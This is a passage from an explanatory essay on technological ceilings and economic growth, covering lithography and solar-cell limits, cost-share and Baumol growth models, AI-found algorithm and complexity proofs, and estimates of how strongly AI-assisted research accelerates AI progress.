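A replacement finally entered large-scale production in 2019, using extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 0.0135 microns (13.5 nanometres). HotHardware's *Intel Foundry And ASML Pass 1 Million Wafers On High-NA EUV Lithography* reports that the original machines can print lines about 26 nanometres apart in one exposure. Newer machines with a larger aperture can print lines 16 nanometres apart, and Intel now uses these machines for some layers of its processors. The resist may set the next limit. *Challenges and limits to patterning using extreme ultraviolet lithography* (2024) explains that each absorbed particle of light alters a small volume of resist around it, which blurs fine details and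 roughens the edges of lines.

Henderson concludes that engineers mistook current performance for an absolute limit because years of small improvements had led them to take the lenses, the resists and the users' needs for granted. Such a mistake can also be self-fulfilling. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. If the makers of optical machines had believed the forecasts and stopped improving their machines, X-rays might have taken over on schedule, and historians would probably have concluded that the physical limit was real.

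### A correct limit on one kind of solar cell

The best-known limit on solar cells has held up better. In 1961 the physicists William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the highest possible efficiency for a cell with a single junction, which in practice means one light-absorbing material. Photons (particles of light) pass through the material if they have less energy than its band gap, the energy needed to free an electron. Photons with more energy than that free an electron, but their extra energy is lost as heat.

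Silicon has a band gap of about 1.1 electronvolts. A green photon carries about 2.3 electronvolts of energy, so more than half of that energy turns into heat. A material with a larger band gap would waste less of each green photon's energy but would absorb less red and infrared light. With the best band gap, a cell with one junction can convert about 33.7% of ordinary sunlight into electricity. Further losses in silicon lower its limit to about 29%.

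A tandem cell avoids this compromise by stacking two materials. An upper layer with a band gap of 1.7 electronvolts can keep up to 74% of a green photon's energy and let redder light through to the silicon below. In ordinary sunlight, two layers can convert at most about 45% of the energy into electricity, and an endless stack about 68%. Laboratory tandems of silicon and a material called perovskite have passed 34%.

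Shockley and Queisser's calculation was correct, and tandem cells do not contradict it. It is misleading only if used as the ceiling for making electricity from sunlight. Carnot's formula for heat engines gives a much higher bound for that purpose. The Sun's surface is at about 5,800 kelvin and the Earth at about 300, so no device can turn more than about 95% of the Sun's heat into work.

### Which calculated limits to trust

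How widely a calculated limit applies depends on what fixes each quantity in its formula. Carnot's formula contains only two temperatures, and its proof covers every possible heat engine. The 33.7% limit for solar cells is calculated for a single junction, so it applies to all single-junction cells and no others. The 1977 lithography limit was calculated for a particular lens, resist, light source and the margin of error users wanted, all of which engineers later changed.

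A calculated limit applies to a purpose only if it would still hold for a device that nobody has thought of yet. Calculations that use only the conservation of energy or the laws of heat usually meet this standard. Calculations that depend on assumptions about what manufacturers can make or what customers will accept do not, even when the assumptions appear in an equation from a physics textbook. Such limits can still help in planning the next few years if someone checks the assumptions regularly.

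Even a correct physical limit gives no date for a slowdown, because people may get stuck long before they reach it. Fisher and Severini describe progress as a race between bottlenecks, B, and the innovations that overcome them, I. They distinguish three possible futures:

- **Stagnation (B > I):** bottlenecks multiply faster than people can overcome them, and each innovation takes more time and effort.
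- **Steady state (B = I):** bottlenecks get harder, but new ideas keep pace.
- **Singularity (B < I):** each innovation makes the next one cheaper, so progress speeds up.

This scheme separates stagnation from a ceiling, since technology could stall far below the limits set by physics. But it doesn't include a way to count bottlenecks or innovations, so we can't use it to forecast which future will come. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and treat it as a problem for people who expect a Singularity. The estimate fits a steady state just as well, because progress would stay constant if research effort doubled every 13 years.

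Fisher and Severini consider the choice between these futures largely a matter of belief about history. Researchers could still narrow the choice by recording how long each bottleneck lasted and how much people gained by overcoming it. Extreme ultraviolet lithography took more than thirty years to go from the first research in the mid-1980s to large-scale production. Machines with a larger aperture, which print lines about 1.6 times closer together, became available only five years later. If waits grew longer across many technologies while gains stayed the same or shrank, that would be a sign of stagnation, even where nobody could calculate a ceiling.

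## Do ceilings on single purposes limit the whole economy?

Even if engineers knew the ceiling for every purpose, they could not predict from that alone how fast the whole economy would grow. Growth also depends on how much people spend on each purpose, and on how their spending changes when some things get cheaper and others do not.

Suppose a task accounts for a share s of all costs and becomes k times cheaper, while the cost of everything else stays the same. If people keep buying things in the same proportions, the cost of what they buy falls from 1 to (1 − s) + s/k. The same resources can then produce more by a factor of

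gain = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

If a task takes 20% of all costs, halving its cost raises output by 11%. Cutting its cost to a tenth raises output by 22%, and making it free raises output by 25%, which is the most that progress on this task can add.

Growth slows long before the task becomes free. If the task's cost halves every two years, output grows by about 7% a year at first. A decade later, the task makes up less than 1% of costs and adds less than 0.3% a year to output, even though its cost is still halving every two years.

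The limit can still be high. If AI did for free the tasks that account for 90% of costs, output would rise tenfold, which would take 116 years at 2% annual growth. If that rise were spread over 20 years, output would grow 12% a year and then stop growing.

### When spending shifts

In practice people change what they buy when prices change. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If it is below 1, people buy more of the cheaper thing but spend less on it in total, and if it is above 1, they spend more.

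Economists add this to the formula with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far buyers shift towards whatever has become cheaper:

gain = ((1 − s) + s k^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 0 this is the original formula, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes k^s. The table shows the factor by which output rises for a task that starts at 20% of costs.

| Fall in the task's cost | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
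|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times cheaper | 1.22 | 1.34 | 1.58 | 2.8 |
| 100 times cheaper | 1.25 | 1.49 | 2.5 | 21 |
| 1,000 times cheaper | 1.25 | 1.54 | 4.0 | 201 |
| Free | 1.25 | 1.56 | no limit | no limit |

Tasks that do not improve limit total output only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. A ceiling on a single purpose therefore limits the whole economy only if people cannot easily replace that purpose with others. Cheap entertainment, for example, does not replace food.

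In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how uneven productivity growth affects spending. A hairdresser today gives about as many haircuts a day as one in 1950, while a factory worker makes far more goods. Hairdressers' wages have risen anyway, because salons compete with other employers for workers, so haircuts have become more expensive relative to factory goods, an effect called Baumol's cost disease. Farming, by contrast, has shrunk as a share of the economy. It employed about 40% of American workers in 1900, but according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) it now produces less than 1% of US GDP. Farmers became far more productive, but people did not want to eat many times more food.

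The term "cost disease" makes the process sound worse than it is. Coey (2025) points out in *Beware arguments from cost disease* that total growth can stagnate even while AI transforms large parts of the economy and greatly raises living standards.

### Tasks that stay slow

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply Baumol's idea to automation. In their model, the economy needs many different tasks, each done by either machines or people, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1. Automation raises the machines' share of the economy by giving them more tasks, but it also lowers that share by making their output cheaper, so people spend a smaller share of their income on it.

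In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth becomes steady, and the owners of machines end up with about a third of all income, even though machines do almost everything. Workers earn the other two thirds because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

Aghion and his co-authors then imagine a superintelligent AI that makes productivity infinite in some tasks but can hardly improve others. If σ is below 1 and the resources for those other tasks are limited, output stays finite. They point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have gained only modestly in efficiency and Carnot's limit leaves little room for further gains. So a physical ceiling on one essential purpose can slow the whole economy. But the model takes the list of essential tasks as given,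 and some tasks stop being essential when people find another way to get what they want, as when a video call replaces a flight.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how much output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. With their preferred σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by a little under 20%.

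That figure assumes the people who used to do cognitive work do nothing afterwards. If they could move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 78%. The actual gain is probably between the two, since programmers would need time to retrain as nurses or electricians.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had kept machines to the tasks machines already did in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened, even with the machines improving as they did. The estimate is rough because they relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated each year. If it is roughly right, a ceiling on what machines can do in one task matters less than a limit on the number of tasks they can do.

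### The demand for computing

The price of computing has fallen faster than almost any other. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) argues that computing's effect on growth depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, an argument he first made in a September 2005 blog post of the same title. If the elasticity is below 1, computers go on doing much the same things at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth shrinks towards zero. If it is above 1, computing takes up a growing share of the economy, which comes to grow as fast as computing does. Quiggin writes that when communications became digital around 1990, their rate of technical progress jumped from 4% or 5% a year to 70%.

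Growth stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1. Quiggin calls this condition a knife-edge, but says the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, keeping information technology's share of the economy roughly constant.

This may not be a coincidence. Quiggin suggests that many problems may be like weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computing. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing adds one useful day to a forecast, and users value every extra day equally. The value of a little more computing is then inversely proportional to how much they already use. If the price falls to a tenth, they buy ten times as much and spend the same amount as before, so the elasticity is 1.

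In November 2026, Quiggin applied the argument to AI. The price of AI computing is falling and demand is growing fast, but he doubts it will grow fast enough to bring in the revenue data-centre companies expect. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centres could need investment of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032. If demand falls short, AI might transform fields such as coding and mathematics while leaving others largely unaffected, and investors would lose most of their money. Quiggin finds this slightly more plausible at present than AI growing so fast that it takes over the economy, though he says nobody can be sure.

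The elasticity measures how much more people buy of a service they already know when its price falls. A model that can do a job earlier models couldn't raises demand at every price, just as demand for graphics chips rose once researchers used them for machine learning. Flat spending on AI in 2026 would therefore be evidence about AI's uses that year, but only weak evidence about later ones.

### Growth that falls towards zero

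Vinding argues that growth rates must fall close to zero soon by cosmic standards. He cites limits on computing and energy, as well as a calculation by Robin Hanson. If the world economy keeps doubling every 15 years, it will double 200 times in 3,000 years. Every atom in the galaxy would then have to support an economy as large as one person's at today's standard of living.

GDP measures value, so new purposes might let it grow without using more matter. Baumol's cost disease works against this. If virtual goods keep getting cheaper and people still need food, housing and energy, they will spend a growing share of their income on physical goods, which do have ceilings.

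Vinding also suggests that the fastest growth may already be over. Around 1965 the world economy grew by about 6% a year. By 2022 it had doubled three times, and it was growing only a little over half as fast. He writes that in all earlier economic history, growth had always been faster after three doublings. He considers it far from certain that growth has passed its peak, and says there could be a new burst before the final decline.

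Other causes explain part of this slowdown. World population grew by about 2% a year in the late 1960s and grows by about 1% now, which accounts for roughly one of the three percentage points. Europe and Japan were also still catching up after the war. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports Charles Jones's observation that electricity, antibiotics and computers did not change that rate. This steady growth is evidence against a long acceleration, but it gives little sign of a long decline. Research has needed ever more effort for the same progress, so the steady rate may have depended on a run of major inventions.

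### If machines can do every task

The case for slow economic growth depends on some task staying slow. If AI and robots could do everything people do, including building more robots, a shortage of workers would no longer hold anything back. No technology in the 150 years Jones covers could do that, so the steady 2% growth of that period is weak evidence of what would happen next.

While people do part of the work, extra machines bring less and less, because there are too few people to work alongside them. When machines do all of it, twice as many machines produce twice as much, as long as there is enough energy and material. In this case, Aghion and colleagues use a standard growth formula:

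growth rate = iA − d

A is the value that a dollar's worth of machinery produces in a year, i is the share of output that goes into new machinery, and d is the share of machinery that wears out each year. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so A is about 0.48. If automated factories reinvested everything (i = 1) and 5% of the machinery wore out each year (d = 0.05), the stock of machinery would grow by 43% a year and double about every two years. The need for mines, power stations and transport would slow this growth in a real system, while better management by AI could speed it up.

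In this formula, growth continues even if A has reached its ceiling. A country that cannot make its power stations more efficient can still build more of them. The main gap in the argument from Carnot's limit is that ceilings on efficiency hold back output only when energy, land or materials run short.

Supporters call such growth an industrial explosion. They expect it to begin with AI systems directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work and build more robots, and much smaller and faster machines might follow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that growth would speed up because twice as many factories make twice as many products, and output more than doubles if a larger population of AIs also finds improvements. Since 1976, the price of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold while installed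 capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price has fallen about 27% with each doubling of capacity.

If robots needed 100 watts each, about as much as a human body, 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power roughly 100 trillion of them. Growing from a million robots to that limit would take 27 doublings, or 27 years at one doubling a year. It would take about five years if robots instead got cheaper as quickly as solar panels have, and no doubling could take less than six weeks, which is roughly how long a rat population needs to double in good conditions.

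Either way, growth on Earth would then level off, so the industrial explosion is an S-curve with a very high ceiling. The speed of the explosion depends on the slowest part of the supply chain. Robots need chips, and people take years to build a chip factory. If robots could assemble everything else in weeks but still needed two years to build a chip factory, they would soon have to wait for chips. Rats need only food and water to grow, so how fast they multiply is a poor guide to how fast a chip factory could copy itself.

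Economists disagree about whether automation has to be complete for growth to become explosive. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to check the machines' work, and that this will prevent a singularity even if it is only 1% of the work. That may be right about infinite growth, but if checking made up 1% of costs and everything else became free, the cost-share formula would allow output to rise a hundredfold.

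In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, machines across the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer sector. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor considers this too slow and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

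Some tasks may always need people because customers want a person to do them. Jones and Tonetti mention professional sport and running a kindergarten class. The supply of land is also fixed, as Conversable Economist notes, so robots could build any number of houses but could not create more beachfront.

### What the figures show so far

AI's measured effect on the economy is small. Furman's *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. Most of the investment goes on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American GDP. In the third quarter of 2026, AI-related imports subtracted about as much from measured growth as AI-related investment added (Econbrowser, *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*, 2026).

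These estimates measure the effect of spending on AI, not what AI can do. Furman left productivity gains out of his simulation. He sees signs of them but calls them "debatable and not large". In *What If?*, the full set of simulations, he also warns that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses.

Direct evidence on productivity is no more dramatic. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that American output per hour rose by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. Another measure, which counts equipment as well as labour and adjusts for how intensively both are used, rose by only 0.07%. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on analysis from June 2026, also finds small effects and reports that most firms use AI little or not at all.

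Such figures are evidence against the prediction that AI would have transformed the economy by 2026. They can't show whether slow tasks will limit growth permanently, because the rival theories predict similar growth in the early years. In their slower scenario, where automation continues at its historical pace, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always keep 3% of them. Growth explodes in the first and falls to a low rate in the second, but the two paths look the same for the next 75 years.

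The faster scenarios are easier to test. If American growth is still near 2% in 2030, machines across the economy are not improving the way computers did, or firms are not using them. A more direct sign of an industrial explosion would be automated factories that built most of their own replacements, faster each time. If care, construction and repairs began to get cheaper compared with manufactured goods, Baumol's slow tasks would be speeding up.

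## Does automated research raise ceilings or only reach them sooner?

AI systems that do research could reach a known limit sooner, disprove a supposed limit, or prove that a limit is real. They cannot raise a limit set by physics or mathematics, but they can raise one set by materials or prices, for example by finding an alloy that withstands hotter steam.

### A limit that turned out to be false

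3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to n², so ten times as many numbers take a hundred times as long. For decades nobody found a method with a smaller exponent, and researchers adopted the working assumption, known as the 3SUM hypothesis, that none exists.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis in October with a method whose exponent is 1.9992. It also lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. Claude also checked the main results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

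The practical gain is tiny. The new method divides the work by n^0.0008, which is 1.017 for a billion numbers. This reduces the work by less than 2%, even before counting the overhead of a more complicated method. Halving the work would require an input of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

The result matters more as evidence about how people come to believe in ceilings. Researchers had inferred the n² limit from their own lack of progress, not calculated it from first principles, and then used it to explain why other problems were hard too. If a fast method for another problem would also have given a fast method for 3SUM, they concluded that the other problem probably had no fast method. After the refutation, the same links worked in the other direction, and one new algorithm sped up a long list of problems.

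The new algorithm was built from old ideas. Earlier work had turned 3SUM into computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Computing those entries one by one is slow, while the fast methods compute every entry, needed or not. The new algorithm takes a fast method from 1982 and leaves out operations that serve only the unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. A limit that rests on people's failure to find something is therefore weak if a machine can search much more thoroughly than they did.

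Mathematicians had also proved that some kinds of method need about n² steps, such as those in which each test involves only three of the numbers. The new algorithm does not contradict those proofs, which, like the limit on single-junction solar cells, apply only to one kind of design. For solving 3SUM by any method, the only obvious limit is that a program has to read all n numbers, so the exponent cannot be below 1. Nobody knows where between 1 and 1.9992 the true limit lies.

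### Limits that turned out to be real

In the same month OpenAI released an AI-produced proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how well computers can solve hard problems approximately. Aaronson explains in *Shtetl-Optimized*, his blog on the theory of computing, that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to get an answer even slightly better than a standard technique gives. NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently only if P = NP, which would mean that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. Most experts think P = NP is false.

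One of these problems is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best split of a large network seems to take impossibly long, but a method from the 1990s quickly finds a split that has, on average, at least 87.8% as many of these links as the best one. Until October, mathematicians had shown only that no efficient method could guarantee more than about 94.1% unless P = NP, so a method that guaranteed 90% was still possible. Now no efficient method can guarantee 90% either, unless P = NP. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whom Aaronson quotes, notes that OpenAI's work also includes a direct proof for this problem that does not rely on the conjecture.

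The 87.8% figure is a ceiling on a purpose because it covers every efficient method, including those nobody has invented. But it applies only to the narrow purpose of guaranteeing a good split for every possible network. Programs can do better than the guarantee on most networks that people want to split.

AI improved the best known method for multiplying matrices, then proved that nobody can improve on the new exponent. Computers multiply matrices, or tables of numbers, to draw graphics and run AI models. The school method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, an exponent of 3. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and later work brought it below 2.372. According to *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson 2026), OpenAI proved in October that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible, and in November that no lower exponent is.

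Many experts had been confident that the true exponent was 2. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, if the overheads stayed the same, an exponent of 2 would have cut the work by a factor of about 31 compared with 2.372, whereas 2.25 cuts it by a factor of about 3. So the ceiling is much closer to existing methods than most experts thought. Programmers can still reduce the overheads, which matter more than the exponent for tables of ordinary size.

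Other proofs from November establish that a limit exists without showing exactly where it lies. The permanent of an n-by-n matrix is a number computed from all its entries. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of n. The fastest known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, far more than the proven minimum, so there may still be a lot of room for improvement. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes an AI proof that rules out one class of large speed-ups from quantum computers, though he adds that most researchers had not expected such speed-ups.

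The results in the news are not a fair sample, so we would learn little from counting the limits AI has removed and those it has confirmed. Both kinds of result are useful, though. Belief in a false limit led IBM to spend heavily on X-ray lithography, and a proof that a limit is real lets researchers stop looking for a way past it. A proof can also leave technology unchanged, as Willems predicted for the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's AI helped to prove in November.

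### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

How much sooner AI could reach the remaining ceilings depends on how much it speeds up research, especially research on AI itself. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026), a technology writer known for predicting the fall in solar and battery prices, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve very fast compared with nearly any other technology.

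His chart of the loop's strength draws on a model by economists and AI researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing it takes to train a model of a given capability. Better algorithms had cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 by 2026. Efficiency affects further progress directly, because the remaining ideas may be harder or easier to find. It also affects progress indirectly, because more efficient training produces more capable AI, which helps with research. The total strength of the loop is

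direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research)

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in its cause. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in human researchers or computing power. The total plays the same role as the exponent r in Ord's equation.

Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises further progress by 0.3% directly and also raises capability by 0.5%, and each 1% gain in capability adds 1% to research. The total is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, which is below 1, so growth gradually slows. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, the total would be 0.3 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3, and growth would speed up. Because the two indirect effects multiply, a small value for either one weakens the whole loop. The paper notes that a hard ceiling on what models can do would have this effect, since algorithms could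 keep getting more efficient while capability stood still.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. They calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point is 9% since companies introduced AI agents that write code, and they think it is rising. Over ten points, gains of 15% per point would make research about 4 times as productive, compared with about 2.4 times for gains of 9%.

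On these figures the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger to reach the threshold, a much smaller gap than Naam's. If his factor of five to ten applied to the same threshold, each point would currently add only 1.5% to 3%. Much of the difference seems to come from the data. Cunningham and colleagues start from reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, while Naam relies on data from OpenAI that he takes to show a weak loop. Engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them, and writing code twice as fast does not halve the length of a project that is waiting for computers to finish an experiment. But AI could help with research in ways that a test of separate tasks would miss.

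*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's other reasons, which are familiar from the wider debate. Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of AI research, that each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing, and that progress shows no sign of accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an intelligence explosion is near, because each unit of progress has cost more than the last. But Smith reports that they do find an acceleration, which contradicts one of Naam's main pieces of evidence.

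Naam writes that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Smith, an economics writer who published the essay, is undecided and thinks it rests on many assumptions. Two of the model's co-authors are also more hesitant than Naam to rule out an explosion. In a note published by METR (2026), they call their figures a very loose first draft. They write that shortages of data, computing or experiments might end an acceleration early, but that the evidence for any of these is not overwhelming.

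The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith also quotes, argues that AI research resembles mathematics because in both a machine can check its answers, practise thousands of times, and find easy gains if it keeps trying to connect distant ideas. The 3SUM result fits that description well. But Lean can check a finished proof without running an experiment, whereas the main stages of training a large model take months. Researchers can test ideas on small models first, but this helps only if the results carry over to large ones.

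### Anthropic's extra year of progress

The most direct evidence for a stronger loop comes from inside Anthropic. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report, commissioned by Anthropic, in which METR estimates that the company's models recently improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI's help with research. Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the public version because it might help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

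The blog series *nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes a different cause for Anthropic's speedup. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason step by step. Its coding agents were too weak at the time to explain this. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, and the company may simply have adopted the same training method later. If so, its progress should stay at the new speed, but if AI's help with research was the cause, progress should keep accelerating as its models improve.

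Even if research only doubled in speed once, a technology that would have levelled off in 2126 would do so in 2076.

### What the loss figures add

Two months after Naam's essay, OpenAI published new evidence on the speed of progress. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If the model always gives the right piece a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69, and if it always gives a quarter, its loss is 1.39.

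Loss can never fall below zero, and its minimum on real text is higher because nobody can predict everything a writer will do. Loss therefore cannot keep falling at a constant rate, and a rapid fall may mean that it is approaching its minimum quickly.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of this measure on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the figures for models since GPT-3.5 (2022). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, as in the formula above, the model's effective number of equally likely continuations fell by about 2% a year before February 2026 and 14% a year afterwards.

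The size of the change depends on how one fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times. It adds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI used only a small sample of text and that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely.

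The data do refute one suspected ceiling. By this measure, GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, which looked like a plateau. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the new figures to confirm that pretraining had not reached its limit. The long pause followed by a jump resembles the step-and-wait pattern that Sood and colleagues found in lamps and printers.

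AI kept improving during the pause because developers found other ways to improve it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, points out that this stage does not affect pretraining loss. Pretraining later started producing gains again.

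The reverse has happened since February 2026. Loss has fallen much faster, but according to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a matching break in trend. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer or more reasoning, and that improving this can raise test scores without changing the loss. That would explain why loss and test scores move separately, but it also means that a sevenfold change in one of them is not a sevenfold acceleration in AI.

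The figures also don't show that AI caused the faster fall. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it already had. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog runs out. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of discoveries about training as early as 2027. If that happens, the fall should continue or get steeper. Measuring the loss reached with a fixed amount of computing would separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power.

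So the loss figures weaken Naam's claim that there is no sign of acceleration, but barely affect his estimate of the loop's strength. Whether progress is accelerating and how strong the loop is are separate questions, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains using a measure from epidemiology. An infection spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average. Similarly, AI research amplifies itself if each improvement leads to a larger total improvement in the next generation of models. Progress can be fast below this threshold, for example when spending rises quickly. The loop can also pass the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, just as an epidemic starts with a handful of cases.

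### How hard is each technology?

Even a very strong loop would only provide better researchers, and some technologies may need much more than that. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are. It quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that within a year or two a population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop inventions such as spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light. Epoch AI finds it plausible that automated AI research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts. It doubts that a shortage of skilled workers is the main obstacle to everything else, and proposes studying one technology at a time:

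1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long they would need to develop the technology, or what resources they would use.

To show that such work can succeed, Epoch AI cites the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. His equation is

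gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass/final mass)

A spacecraft needs a speed of about 11.2 km/s to escape Earth, ignoring air resistance. Burning liquid hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, so the rocket has to start with about 13 times its final mass. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of about 1 km/s, so the rocket would have to start with more than 70,000 times its final mass. Tsiolkovsky was right that a rocket could escape Earth on liquid fuel but not on gunpowder. His calculation did not rule out every solid fuel, and engineers later made ones with much faster exhaust, which have put satellites into orbit.

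The other example is the writer Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, made about 19 years before such a system existed. A satellite about 36,000 km above the equator takes one day to go round the Earth, so it stays above the same place. It has a line of sight to about 42% of the surface, and three evenly spaced satellites can relay signals almost everywhere outside the polar regions.

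Epoch AI admits that it picked these successes and that many similar forecasts may have failed. The successes also show only that a design was possible, not when anyone would build it. In one respect, Tsiolkovsky and Clarke had an easier task than someone estimating how long it would take to cure Alzheimer's disease. The physics they needed was already known, while the person estimating a cure does not yet know which process a drug should stop.

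Epoch AI responds to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by arguing that this isn't necessary. If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. But if analysts find no quick way for expert-level systems to build it, a smarter system may still find one, as Claude did on 3SUM, where the experts had failed. These estimates are therefore stronger evidence that something would be fast than that it would be slow, unless the delay comes from a step that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

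Suppose a technology needs 200,000 person-years of thinking and twelve six-month experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. If a million AI systems work at human speed and can divide the thinking evenly, they finish it in about ten weeks, but the experiments still take six years. Making the systems a hundred times faster cuts the thinking to less than a day, which shortens the whole project by ten weeks at most. If better judgement let them predict results well enough to need only four experiments, the total would fall to about two years.

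### Waiting for experiments

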